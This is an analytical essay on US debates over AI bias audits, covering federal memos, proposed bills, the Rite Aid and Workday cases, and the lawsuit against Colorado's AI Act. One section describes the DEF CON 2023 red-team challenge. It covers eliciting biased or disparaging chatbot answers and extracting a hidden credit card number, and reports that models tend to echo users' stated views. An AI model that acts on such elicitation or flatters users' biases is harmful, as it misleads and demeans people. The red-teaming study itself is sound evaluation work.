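3. It reduced any disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.
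4. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it stopped using the system for its decisions.

Vice President Kamala Harris gave reporters the example of a veterans' hospital that wanted to use AI to help doctors diagnose patients. The Department of Veterans Affairs would first have to show that the software did not produce racially biased diagnoses. Under the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a private hospital chain would have had to evaluate and report any such bias, but could have kept the software if it recorded its reasons.

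An office in the same agency that had not helped develop the system also had to review the impact assessment and test results, so this was an internal audit. Agencies could obtain extensions, and an agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to rights or safety or seriously obstruct critical operations. The memo set no numerical limit on disparities, so agencies had to decide for themselves which differences were significant and whether they had done enough about them.

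The main advantage of this approach was practical, since an agency that makes the decisions already holds the records of how it treated people and can switch the system off without a court order. The White House could also impose the approach without a vote in Congress, though a later White House could revoke it the same way.

President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and three days later ordered OMB to revise M-24-10. That memo remained in force until April 3, 2025, when OMB replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo keeps much of the old memo's structure. It applies to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety, including access to jobs, housing and credit. Agencies must test these systems before use, write an impact assessment, have someone in the agency who did not develop the system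 review it, monitor the results and offer people a way to appeal. They had a year to comply, and they must stop using systems that don't meet the requirements.

OMB dropped the requirement to test for bias. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment to address potential effects on civil rights, but it does not separately require agencies to compare a system's performance across demographic groups or reduce the disparities they find. Agencies may still make the comparison and are still bound by anti-discrimination law, but they can probably satisfy the memo's testing requirement by testing only overall accuracy. A system can be accurate overall while making most of its mistakes about one group. Agencies also had little encouragement to do more, because President Trump ordered them later that April to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

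### Licensing or self-certification

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy and technology. They announced their framework on September 8, 2023, as a plan for legislation, without bill text. In the version from Senator Blumenthal's office, developers would have to register with an independent oversight body and obtain a license if they built "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. An applicant would need programs for managing risk, testing before release, governing data and reporting incidents, and the oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses.

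The senators proposed to deal with discrimination mostly through liability, and did not include a bias test. The oversight body and private citizens could both sue a company when its systems "violate civil rights". Companies would also have to tell people when AI was making decisions about them, and those people would have a right to human review. The Algorithmic Accountability Act does not give individuals a right to sue.

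Blumenthal told the *New York Times* that lawmakers did not want to repeat their failure to agree on laws for social media companies (Kang, 2023, *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws*). Licensing suits that aim because a regulator can act before a product has millions of users. It also assigns auditing to a public body that doesn't depend on the developer for fees. The senators wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, since a regulator can also grow too close to the companies it licenses.

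Industry was divided. Sam Altman of OpenAI had told one of the subcommittee's hearings that he supported licensing and an independent agency, while Kang noted that IBM and Google had argued against a new oversight office. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, backed licenses for advanced general-purpose models and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called the framework "a strong and positive step". The support from OpenAI and Microsoft shows that these large developers thought they could accept a license, but not that licensing would reduce bias. A new competitor might also find a license much harder to get than they would.

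An oversight body licensing a general model like GPT-4 also could not see how employers and lenders would later use it, for example to rank résumés, which is a weakness of any check made before release. A license for "high-risk situations" might cover such uses, but the senators' only example was facial recognition, and they did not say whether a résumé screener would need a license.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators' closest later bill to that framework is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, which would make developers of the most powerful systems submit them to a testing program at the Department of Energy. The bill keeps the idea of compulsory government testing but concentrates on dangers such as loss of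 control and use by hostile powers, rather than on bias.

Senators John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, designed their November 2023 bill to avoid licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Senators Unveil Certification Bill for High-Impact AI* (2023), they argued that self-certification would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government and leave more room for innovation. Self-certification has a respectable precedent, since US carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards. A regulator that does not have to approve every product can spend its time on the ones that seem to break the rules.

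But the certificates would not have covered most of the systems that bias audits usually examine. As introduced, the *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* would have required self-certification only for "critical-impact" systems, which include certain uses in criminal justice, critical infrastructure and the collection of biometric data without consent. Deployers of these systems would also have had to assess how they manage harmful bias, among other things. The Commerce Department could not have enforced this part of the law until it had written the standards.

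Systems used for decisions on jobs, housing, credit, education, health care and insurance fall into a lower class, called "high-impact". A deployer would send the Commerce Department a report before using one and every year afterwards. The report would describe the system's purpose, its data and the tests done to ensure that it is "safe, reliable, and effective". The list of required contents does not mention bias or differences between groups. Deployers could withhold trade secrets.

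Many employers might not even have had to send the report. The bill counts a system as high-impact only if it poses a significant risk to safety or to constitutional rights, and it defines significant risk as a combination of "severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration" risk. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments, while a private employer's duty not to discriminate comes from statutes such as Title VII. A company could therefore argue that even a biased résumé screener threatened no constitutional right.

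The penalties were modest for a large company, at up to $300,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The Commerce Department could ban a critical-impact system after an intentional violation, but it could not use a risk assessment as grounds to keep a system off the market. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, recommended giving the department that power, raising fines with a company's revenue, and ending the "right to cure", which let companies correct a violation before any penalty.

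Thune and Klobuchar's bill got further than the others. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it on July 31, 2024, and Thune asked the Democratic leader to bring it to the floor (Office of Senator Thune, *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee*, 2024). The committee sent an amended version to the full Senate that December, but the Senate did not pass it, and it lapsed when the session ended in January 2025. The bill's bipartisan support suggests that reports and self-certification were easier to agree on than the alternatives, though it contained very little about discrimination.

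### Voluntary commitments and the DEF CON event

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outside experts test major new models before release for risks including bias and discrimination, and to publish reports on the models' limits and effects on fairness. The argument for voluntary commitments was that the companies could start immediately, while Congress had not yet agreed on anything. But the commitments defined no acceptable level of bias, and nobody was assigned to check whether the companies kept them. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same subjects. Congress has not passed a general law of that kind, and the White House agreed on a new set of voluntary commitments with AI companies in September 2026.

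The public test took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence organized it with SeedAI and AI Village, and the White House helped design it. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023), Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote that the organizers had based the test on the risks in two federal documents, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Participants could query language models from eight developers but had no inside access.

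Participants chose from 21 challenges, typed messages to a chatbot and submitted the conversation for grading when they thought they had completed the challenge. Three of the challenges dealt directly with bias, according to the organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*. In one, participants tried to get the model to assert that people of a certain group were less "valuable" than others. In another, they tried to elicit a factual error based on a demographic assumption, such as the claim that Elon Musk is Black because he comes from Africa. In the third, "overcorrection", they had to show that a model treated similar questions about a majority and a minority group inconsistently because it was overly protective of the minority.

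Over two and a half days, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models. They submitted 6,384 of these, and graders accepted 2,702, or 42%, although the slides give the figure as 45%. The three bias challenges drew 1,684 conversations in total, fewer than the 2,350 for the most popular challenge, which was to extract a hidden credit card number.

The chatbots seldom disparaged a group outright. According to ITPro Today, 24% of submissions that tried to get a model to call one group less valuable succeeded, compared with 76% of those that tried to elicit faulty arithmetic. Attempts to elicit overcorrection succeeded 40% of the time. Some of the bias participants found was subtler. OPB's *AI is biased. The White House is working with hackers* (2023) describes a conversation about a historically Black college or university in which a chatbot suggested that a participant named Davis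 tell her parents she could run fast and dance well. Davis said the response was good because it meant she had broken the chatbot.

The organizers' final report, summarized in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), found that users can draw out biased answers unintentionally. People tend to talk to a chatbot as they would to a person and mention their own views and circumstances, and the model may then give the answer they seem to want. In most cases the model's response was as harmful as what the user had written, and in a few it calmed the conversation down. A test made up of neutral, one-line questions would therefore miss bias that appears only after a user has revealed an opinion.

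The success rates are much less useful as a measure of how biased the models were. They are shares of the conversations that participants chose to submit after deliberately trying to produce a failure, so a rate of 24% does not mean that a chatbot disparages some group in a quarter of its ordinary conversations. A participant needed only one bad answer to succeed. To learn whether a model gives worse career advice to women, a tester would need to ask the same questions many times for men and women and compare the answers. Only the overcorrection challenge required participants to show answers for two groups side by side, and it drew 191 conversations, the fewest of any challenge.

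The published results also couldn't be used to compare companies, because the organizers analyzed the conversations without labels showing which vendor's model had produced them. The systems weren't equivalent either. Some vendors supplied research models with little safety training, and others supplied products with additional filters. People from Humane Intelligence, Google and Cohere wrote the report, and Google and Cohere had models in the test. According to the summary, they carried out the analysis independently and let the event's partners review the report before publication, but an accounting firm with the same relationship to a client could not act as its auditor.

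Later that month, while the organizers were still analyzing the data, Mislove wrote that the event had shown external red-teaming to be an effective way to identify risks, including bias and discrimination. The later results support him when it comes to finding examples. *Recommendations for Using Red Teaming for AI Accountability* (2023), a policy brief from the research institute Data & Society, was more cautious about using red-teaming to judge whole systems. It argued that red-teaming suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a chatbot reveals a credit card number, but works badly when people disagree about the outcome they want, as with fairness. It also recommended using red-teaming only where someone has committed the plans and resources to act on the results.

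At DEF CON in 2023, the organizers gave the data to the companies to help them improve their models, but no company had to change anything. The second event, in August 2024, had a more definite procedure. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how participants looked for flaws in a single named model, OLMo, and a panel from OLMo's own safety program decided which reports justified changes to the model's public documentation. Participants received cash for those reports.

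## The case against requiring audits: existing law, cost and false assurance

Congress has still not required companies to submit their AI systems to independent bias audits, and some of the opposition came from groups that agree on little else. Business groups told NTIA that the law already punishes discrimination by software, and that mandatory audits would be expensive and premature. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants much tighter control of the technology industry, objected that audits are too weak and may help companies keep harmful systems in use. The two objections need separate answers, because stricter audits would address some of AI Now's concerns but increase the costs that businesses object to.

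### Voluntary standards and the laws already in force

In its comments to NTIA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), the country's largest business lobby, reported "strong apprehensions regarding any mandatory third-party audit requirement" and said that the field first needed more research, standardization and practitioners. A mandate that comes too early makes companies buy reports of uncertain quality from whoever sells them. NTIA partly conceded the point in 2024, writing that auditing every high-risk system "may not currently be feasible" because the supply of AI audits was "still immature", as the law firm Wiley noted in *New Report from NTIA Calls for More AI Regulation*.

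According to the Chamber, an audit or assessment can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Vendors would pass the cost on to their customers, and start-ups that could not afford it might merge with larger companies or stay out of the market. The Chamber gave no source for the figure, but the argument is plausible for small vendors. If an audit cost $500,000, a vendor with ten customers would have to charge each of them $50,000 to recover the cost, while one with 11,500 customers, roughly the number that the software company Workday reports, would need only about $43 from each. The argument is much weaker for large vendors, whose tools screen the most people. It is stronger if every employer must also pay for an audit of its own applicants, since employers can't share that cost.

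The Chamber favored the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, over a mandate. Congress had instructed NIST to write the framework, but companies don't have to follow it. NIST recommends that they examine a system throughout its life and in the setting where people use it, using both statistics and other evidence, and document their trade-offs. The Chamber particularly looked forward to NIST's "profiles", versions of the framework adapted to a specific use. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation argued in her 2024 statement, published by ITIF, that voluntary frameworks are "more adaptable, dynamic, and effective" in a fast-changing field.

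Adaptability is an advantage, since NIST can revise its advice without waiting for Congress. But Omaar's short statement offered no evidence that such frameworks are more effective, and the Chamber acknowledged that companies were still learning how to adopt NIST's. The AI Now Institute pointed out that the framework also endorses independent third-party audits. A company that followed it closely might therefore hire an auditor anyway, so the disagreement is largely about whether the government should require an audit.

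The Chamber answered that companies already have "strong incentives to mitigate and avoid harm" because they risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Banks follow federal guidance on managing the risks of their models, and state insurance regulators enforce their own definitions of unfair discrimination, so a general audit law could duplicate work that banks and insurers already do. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research center at Utah State University, similarly argued that NTIA had paid too little attention to existing accountability mechanisms. It wanted the agency to identify any sustained market failures before the government acted.

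The Chamber did accept that developers should have to give deployers instructions detailed enough to test for bias and reduce it. It also proposed that any law on algorithmic bias include an affirmative defense, so that a company could defeat a claim by showing that it had tested its own system and taken active steps to correct the problem. This would reduce the risk, which supporters of audits had also noticed, that a plaintiff could use a company's own tests against it. But a company could try to earn the defense with an easy test. A legislature could prevent that by reserving the defense for companies that pass an independent audit, which would encourage audits without requiring them.

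The Chamber relied mainly on a joint statement on automated systems to argue that existing law was adequate. The Justice Department, the FTC, the EEOC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued the statement in April 2023, the month NTIA opened its inquiry. The Chamber concluded from it that "many existing laws allow for necessary oversight" of AI. The EEOC's May 2023 guidance, which warned about vendors' tools, applied the same idea to hiring.

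These documents explained which laws companies had to obey, a question an auditor has no authority to decide. But they did not contain selection rates for any product, which a bias audit would supply, so an employer could not tell from them whether its résumé screener disadvantaged women.

The guidance was also easy to withdraw. The EEOC had deleted it by the time of a May 2025 ruling in the lawsuit against Workday, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. By then, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to move away from disparate-impact enforcement. Title VII had not changed, and applicants could still sue. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action*, predicted few or no new federal disparate-impact cases but more private lawsuits and state claims. In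 2023 the Chamber could point to four agencies that had publicly said they would apply existing law to AI, but two years later its argument depended much more on what private plaintiffs could find out and prove.

### The Rite Aid order

The FTC's December 2023 action against Rite Aid is probably the best example of existing law being enforced against the use of AI. The FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to identify people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other wrongdoing. The software compared shoppers with tens of thousands of images, many of poor quality, from security cameras, employees' phones and news stories. After a match, employees might follow or search the shopper, order her to leave or call the police.

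The FTC said that the system produced thousands of false matches, flagged one person at dozens of stores across the country, and was more likely to produce false matches in stores in plurality-Black and Asian communities than in plurality-White ones. FTC commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said an employee searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. In another case, employees called the police on a Black customer after an alert based on an image that someone later described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

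To settle the case, Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance and agreed to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. An auditor could not have imposed these terms. The FTC did not need an AI-specific law to bring the case, because its central charge was that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers from harm.

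The order came late, though. Rite Aid told The Record, a news site, that it had used the technology in a limited pilot and stopped more than three years earlier, before the FTC began investigating. The company had not told customers about the system and had discouraged employees from revealing it, so a wrongly identified shopper would have had trouble knowing what to complain about.

An audit before the launch could have caught part of the problem cheaply. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's summary of the allegations, Rite Aid's vendors expressly disclaimed the accuracy of their technology, and Rite Aid did not ask whether they had tested it. An auditor who requested the test results would have quickly discovered this.

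But an auditor who tested only the vendor's software with clear photographs might well have approved it. Many of the errors probably arose because Rite Aid loaded images that fell below its own quality standard. The harm came from what employees did with the alerts, and an auditor who looked only at error rates would have missed the searches and the calls to the police. Rite Aid did not track false matches, so even an auditor working in the stores would have had to run a new trial. A useful mandate would have had to cover the deployer as well as the vendor and require the deployer to keep records.

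### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), relaying Reuters reporting. The plaintiffs say some rejections came within hours, which makes them doubt that a person read the applications.

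The case tests whether applicants can hold a vendor responsible as well as the employer. Judge Rita Lin found that Workday was not an "employment agency" but could plausibly be its customers' "agent", because they had allegedly given it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a collective action over age discrimination, which applicants aged 40 and over could choose to join. She reasoned that a low score might amount to a recommendation not to hire (Mealey's, *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*).

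Lin allowed more claims to proceed in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). She ruled that California's discrimination law could protect applicants in other states, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through indirect signs, such as gaps in employment history. The plaintiffs asked in September for permission to sue on behalf of nationwide classes. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

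Workday's November filings, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), show how little the lawsuit has established about the tools' effects. Workday argues that there is "no evidence" its AI features scored or screened the overwhelming majority of the people in the collective, that the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include applicants' ages, and that their expert offered no opinion on causation. These are one side's arguments, but if Workday describes the data correctly, the plaintiffs still can't compare selection rates, the first step in a bias audit, after nearly four years.

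An audit law could have required someone to record whom the software scored and how each group fared, but if it covered only race and sex, the records for age would still be missing. An auditor would also face some of the complications Workday describes. Two companies built the three features in dispute and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. A single test of "Workday's AI" would therefore provide little evidence about any particular employer.

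Workday argues that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. This could mean that the features make little difference, but the declarations can't show whether the employers' overall pass rates differed, because people who got the job have little reason to join such a lawsuit. Finding out would require comparing all the applicants at both kinds of employer.

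The age claim also shows that existing law can be unsettled. Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants sue over disparate impact, and cited two federal appeals courts that agree, according to HR Dive. The federal court in which Mobley sued had taken the opposite view in 2017. Under either reading, an auditor could measure how older applicants fare, but only the courts or Congress can decide which reading is correct, and this lawsuit may help to settle the question.

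In the meantime, applicants must rely on Workday's statement to Reuters that it tests its products "rigorously" to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. The statement included no test results. Supporters of audits would say that outsiders usually learn this little about voluntary testing. They can also point out that few people have filed similar lawsuits, even though surveys cited by Reuters found that more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. Experts told Reuters that one reason may be that many applicants don't know when an employer is using AI. The small number of cases is therefore poor evidence that discrimination is rare, and the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive than the Chamber suggested.

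### Audits as false assurance

In *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits* (2023), AI Now objected to making audits, impact assessments and access to data the center of AI policy, because companies can absorb such procedures as "a cost of doing business" while continuing much as before. It accepted that companies are too secretive about their systems and that closer scrutiny is valuable, but it saw the industry's enthusiasm as a warning sign. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and Amazon had all publicized internal tools or programs for finding bias, yet Microsoft laid off its AI ethics and society team in March 2023.

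AI Now's first complaint was that these policies move work from companies to people with far less money. Laws that give researchers access to a platform's data depend on enough researchers having the time and skill to use it. The company may also control who gets access, reject a project as too burdensome or demand to review the findings before publication. In 2021 Meta disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Proposals to involve the communities that a system harms can also shift work onto those communities by making them help repair it.

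AI Now also argued that auditors reduce harm to what they can count. Bias testing is the most developed part of the field, but testers often examine systems in laboratory-like conditions rather than in the workplace or police force that will use them. They sort people into racial categories as though these were natural facts. They can also miss a more basic question, which AI Now took from the writers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?"

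Suppose Rite Aid had corrected its facial recognition software until it was equally accurate for Black and White shoppers. An auditor who compared error rates would have passed it, even though the company would still have been secretly checking customers' faces against a list of suspects. Someone who thinks no shop should do this would consider the audit worse than useless, because the company could cite it in its defense.

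This is a version of the "audit-washing" that Mozilla warned about. *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, written for the German Marshall Fund by Julia Tréhu and Ellen Goodman, who later wrote NTIA's report, examined the problem. AI Now drew on their work for an example from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo audits for "systemic risks to fundamental rights". That phrase is broad enough to let auditors choose easy questions, and Deloitte had proposed to apply its own methods where the law specified none. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, said she would never agree to audit Facebook, because its harms were too diffuse for any simple template.

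AI Now preferred clear prohibitions, enforced by regulators who investigate specific violations. Its examples were the Australian competition authority's examination of the travel site Trivago's algorithms and the British privacy regulator's investigation of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. Investigators in such cases had a defined standard and could weigh technical findings alongside other evidence, including testimony from executives. But these investigations were effectively audits, because outsiders examined an AI system against a stated standard. AI Now's objection was therefore narrower than the title of its paper implies. It opposed open-ended audits with no agreed definition of harm, especially where the company or a firm it hires sets the scope.

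Supporters of audits can reply, fairly convincingly, that the complaint about burdens applies well to laws that only open data to volunteers, but much less to a law that makes the company pay for the examination. EPIC had asked for compulsory audits partly to take that burden off the public.

Supporters of audits can also answer that measuring a system's harms often comes before banning it. The FTC's case against Rite Aid rested partly on evidence of where false matches were more common. AI Now itself credited outside audits with building public opposition to AI harms, including Gender Shades, a 2018 MIT project that tested commercial facial analysis software for differences by skin type and gender. Goodman and Tréhu were concerned about audit-washing, but they still called the spread of audits and of laws requiring them "welcome developments" because audits can make companies more accountable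 while leaving room for innovation.

The charge that audits legitimize bad systems is harder to answer. EPIC and CAIDP wanted legal standards and penalties, which would stop a company from passing with an empty report but would not stop a system that meets the standard and still shouldn't exist. An auditor can't decide on the public's behalf whether a system should exist, so a legislature would have to decide which uses to ban and then require audits of the rest. But legislators who have passed an audit law may not go on to pass bans. AI Now believed that audits were already displacing stronger measures, but its evidence was mostly the popularity of audit proposals, which doesn't show that bans would otherwise have passed.

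### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The Chamber's position depends on the claim that companies facing liability will find and fix most serious bias on their own. Researchers could test this by having independent auditors examine a random sample of hiring tools that vendors say they have already checked. The sample would have to be random because lawsuits draw attention to the tools most suspected of bias, while vendors who volunteer for an audit probably expect a good result. If the auditors seldom found a serious disparity that the vendor had missed or left uncorrected, a mandate would add little except cost. If they found many, the Chamber would have to explain why existing incentives had failed. To assess the cost of a mandate, researchers would need to know what auditors charge and how many small vendors leave a market after an audit law takes effect.

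Testing AI Now's argument requires evidence about how people use audits. Researchers could show hiring managers a favorable audit that tested a résumé screener only for race and sex bias, then ask how much they trust the screener with disabled applicants. If the audit raised their trust as much for disability as for race, it would be creating false assurance. Researchers could also track whether companies withdraw or repair tools after bad results, and whether places with audit laws become less likely to ban particular uses. The Rite Aid and Workday cases don't provide this evidence, because neither involved a compulsory bias audit whose effects researchers could observe. New York City's law allows a more direct test, though it lacks the legal standard that EPIC and CAIDP considered essential.

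## The case that bias-audit mandates themselves discriminate

Business groups objected to the cost of bias audits, and AI Now warned that the audits might achieve little. Conservative critics object more fundamentally that a duty to find and reduce gaps between groups will itself cause discrimination. They argue that a company under that pressure may favor some people because of their race or sex, or may make a system give false answers where it used to give true ones. The first concern applies mostly to software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, and the second to chatbots. The federal government adopted both concerns as policy in 2025, and both were part of a 2026 lawsuit over Colorado's AI law.

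### Fears about speech in 2023

In April 2023, the week NTIA opened its inquiry, Fox News reported that the Biden administration was pursuing rules that "would require government audits" of AI systems, possibly including checks for misinformation. The report overstated how far the plan had got, since NTIA had only asked questions, but the part about misinformation was accurate. NTIA head Alan Davidson had said in a Pittsburgh speech that audits might show whether AI systems "promote misinformation, disinformation, or other misleading content". In the same speech he said that hidden biases in mortgage algorithms had led to higher denial rates for communities of color.

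Davidson was describing two very different jobs for an auditor. An auditor can count denied mortgages, but to find misinformation, they have to decide which statements are misleading. Fox News observed that Republicans and Democrats seemed unable to agree on a definition of misinformation. The Department of Homeland Security set up a Disinformation Governance Board in 2022 and soon dismantled it, after Republicans warned that it would attack political opinions. An official audit of a chatbot's answers could have drawn the same objection.

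The article also quoted Elon Musk, who had written in December 2022 that training AI "to be woke — in other words, lie" was deadly. Musk was worried about what developers were doing voluntarily, before any government required it. In 2023 he founded the AI company xAI, which later brought the lawsuit against Colorado.

### How the objection became federal policy

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed on April 23, 2025, aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Under this doctrine, a practice can be illegal because of its unequal results. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) argued that such liability violates the Constitution by requiring "race-oriented policies and practices to rebalance outcomes along racial lines". The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of civil rights groups, replied in *Trump's Executive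 Order* that the order also pushed agencies to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements won under the doctrine.

Agencies have done much of this. The EEOC told its offices to close pending complaints that rested only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, and it has sent the White House its proposal to rescind the 1978 Guidelines. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its disparate-impact rules under Title VI, the statute on programs that take federal money. Private plaintiffs must prove intent under Title VI, so the withdrawal left little protection against unintended disparities in the programs the department funds. The president could not repeal the statutes, so a rejected applicant can still sue an employer but can expect little federal help.

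A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, followed on July 23, 2025. It sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", is that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, put historical accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", is that a model should be nonpartisan and its developer should not deliberately build in ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's main example of an ideology to keep out is diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

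OMB turned these principles into purchasing rules in memo M-26-04, issued on December 11, 2025, and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Vendors must supply:

- a policy on acceptable use
- documents describing the model and its limits
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more detail can ask how the vendor trained the model, what standing instructions shape its answers, and how it scored on tests for bias. Most of this evidence comes from the vendor, and the memo does not require an independent audit. Under the July order, a vendor that loses its contract because its model violated the principles may have to pay for the model's removal.

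The federal government therefore still examines AI for bias, but in language models it now looks mainly for ideological bias. An agency buying a chatbot has to consider whether the vendor built a political slant into it. The same agency no longer has a specific duty to test whether its benefits software makes more mistakes about Black applicants, because OMB dropped that requirement when it replaced the Biden administration's memo. The new policy also requires officials to judge which answers are neutral, a power close to the one critics feared in 2023. The government has more freedom to set terms for products it buys than to regulate what companies sell to everyone else, but vendors may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers, so those terms could affect other customers too.

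The third order, issued in December on the same day as the memo, created an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's law, which it said "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The April order had already told the attorney general to review whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. An executive order cannot cancel a state law; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. The White House asked Congress for uniform national rules in March 2026, and the Justice Department went to court the following month.

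### What Colorado required

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in decisions about jobs, housing, lending, education, health care, insurance, legal services and essential government services. Developers had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and to tell deployers how they had tested for it. If a developer learned that its system had probably caused such discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general. Deployers had to adopt a policy for managing risk and complete an impact assessment every year. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, with penalties of $20,000 per violation.

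Unlike most audit proposals, the act required companies to address the risks they found as well as report them. It did not require independent audits or set a maximum gap between groups.

Polis, a Democrat, signed "with reservations". He wrote that discrimination laws generally focus on intentional conduct, while this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Republicans were therefore not the only ones to raise this objection. His description leaves out the disparate-impact doctrine, which had been part of employment law for more than 50 years. In August 2025 the legislature delayed the act's effective date from February to June 30, 2026, without changing its other provisions.

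### The free speech argument

xAI sued on April 9, 2026. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the company argued that the act was too vague and regulated business outside Colorado, since it could apply to a system anywhere if one Colorado resident was affected. The claims that matter most for bias audits concerned free speech and equal protection.

In its speech claim, xAI argues that choosing the training data for Grok, its language model, and writing the instructions that guide the model's answers are editorial decisions that the First Amendment protects. It said that complying with the act would require it to retrain or constrain Grok to reflect Colorado's views on fairness. xAI's consumer chatbot and business products use the same model, so a change meant for recruiters might also affect the answers Grok gives to someone asking about history.

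This is a serious concern for a general-purpose model, but xAI had more options under the act than the complaint suggests. The duty of care covered only the "intended and contracted uses" of a high-risk system. xAI already forbids consumers to use Grok for high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit or housing, though its business terms contain no express ban. It could have added one, though it would have lost some customers, or restricted the business product without retraining the underlying model.

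It is also doubtful that a recommendation to reject an applicant deserves the same protection as an answer about history. A human recruiter's recommendation consists of words too, and employment law has long applied to decisions based on such recommendations. The lawyers Cooper, Weaver and colleagues report in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* that xAI brought a related challenge to California's law on disclosing training data, and appealed after a court refused to block the law. But a duty to disclose is easier to defend than a duty to change a product, so the California ruling may not have helped Colorado much.

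### The equal protection argument

The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on April 24. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads its civil rights division, said that laws requiring companies to "infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal". It was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to LawFuel, a legal news site. The legal argument was more careful than the press release. As the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) summarizes it, the main claim runs roughly as follows:

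1. The act makes companies liable for unintended gaps between groups, on the basis of "statistics alone".
2. To avoid liability, a company will adjust its model with race and sex in mind until the gaps shrink.
3. Jobs and university places are limited, so raising one group's share lowers another's.
4. The state has therefore forced the company to discriminate intentionally, which the Fourteenth Amendment does not allow.

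The first step is the weakest, because Colorado prohibited only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. A company that could show its screener measured what the job required would have had a good defense. But the act did not define "reasonable care", and xAI complained that developers could not tell when they had done enough. A cautious company might adjust its model anyway because that would be cheaper than going to court.

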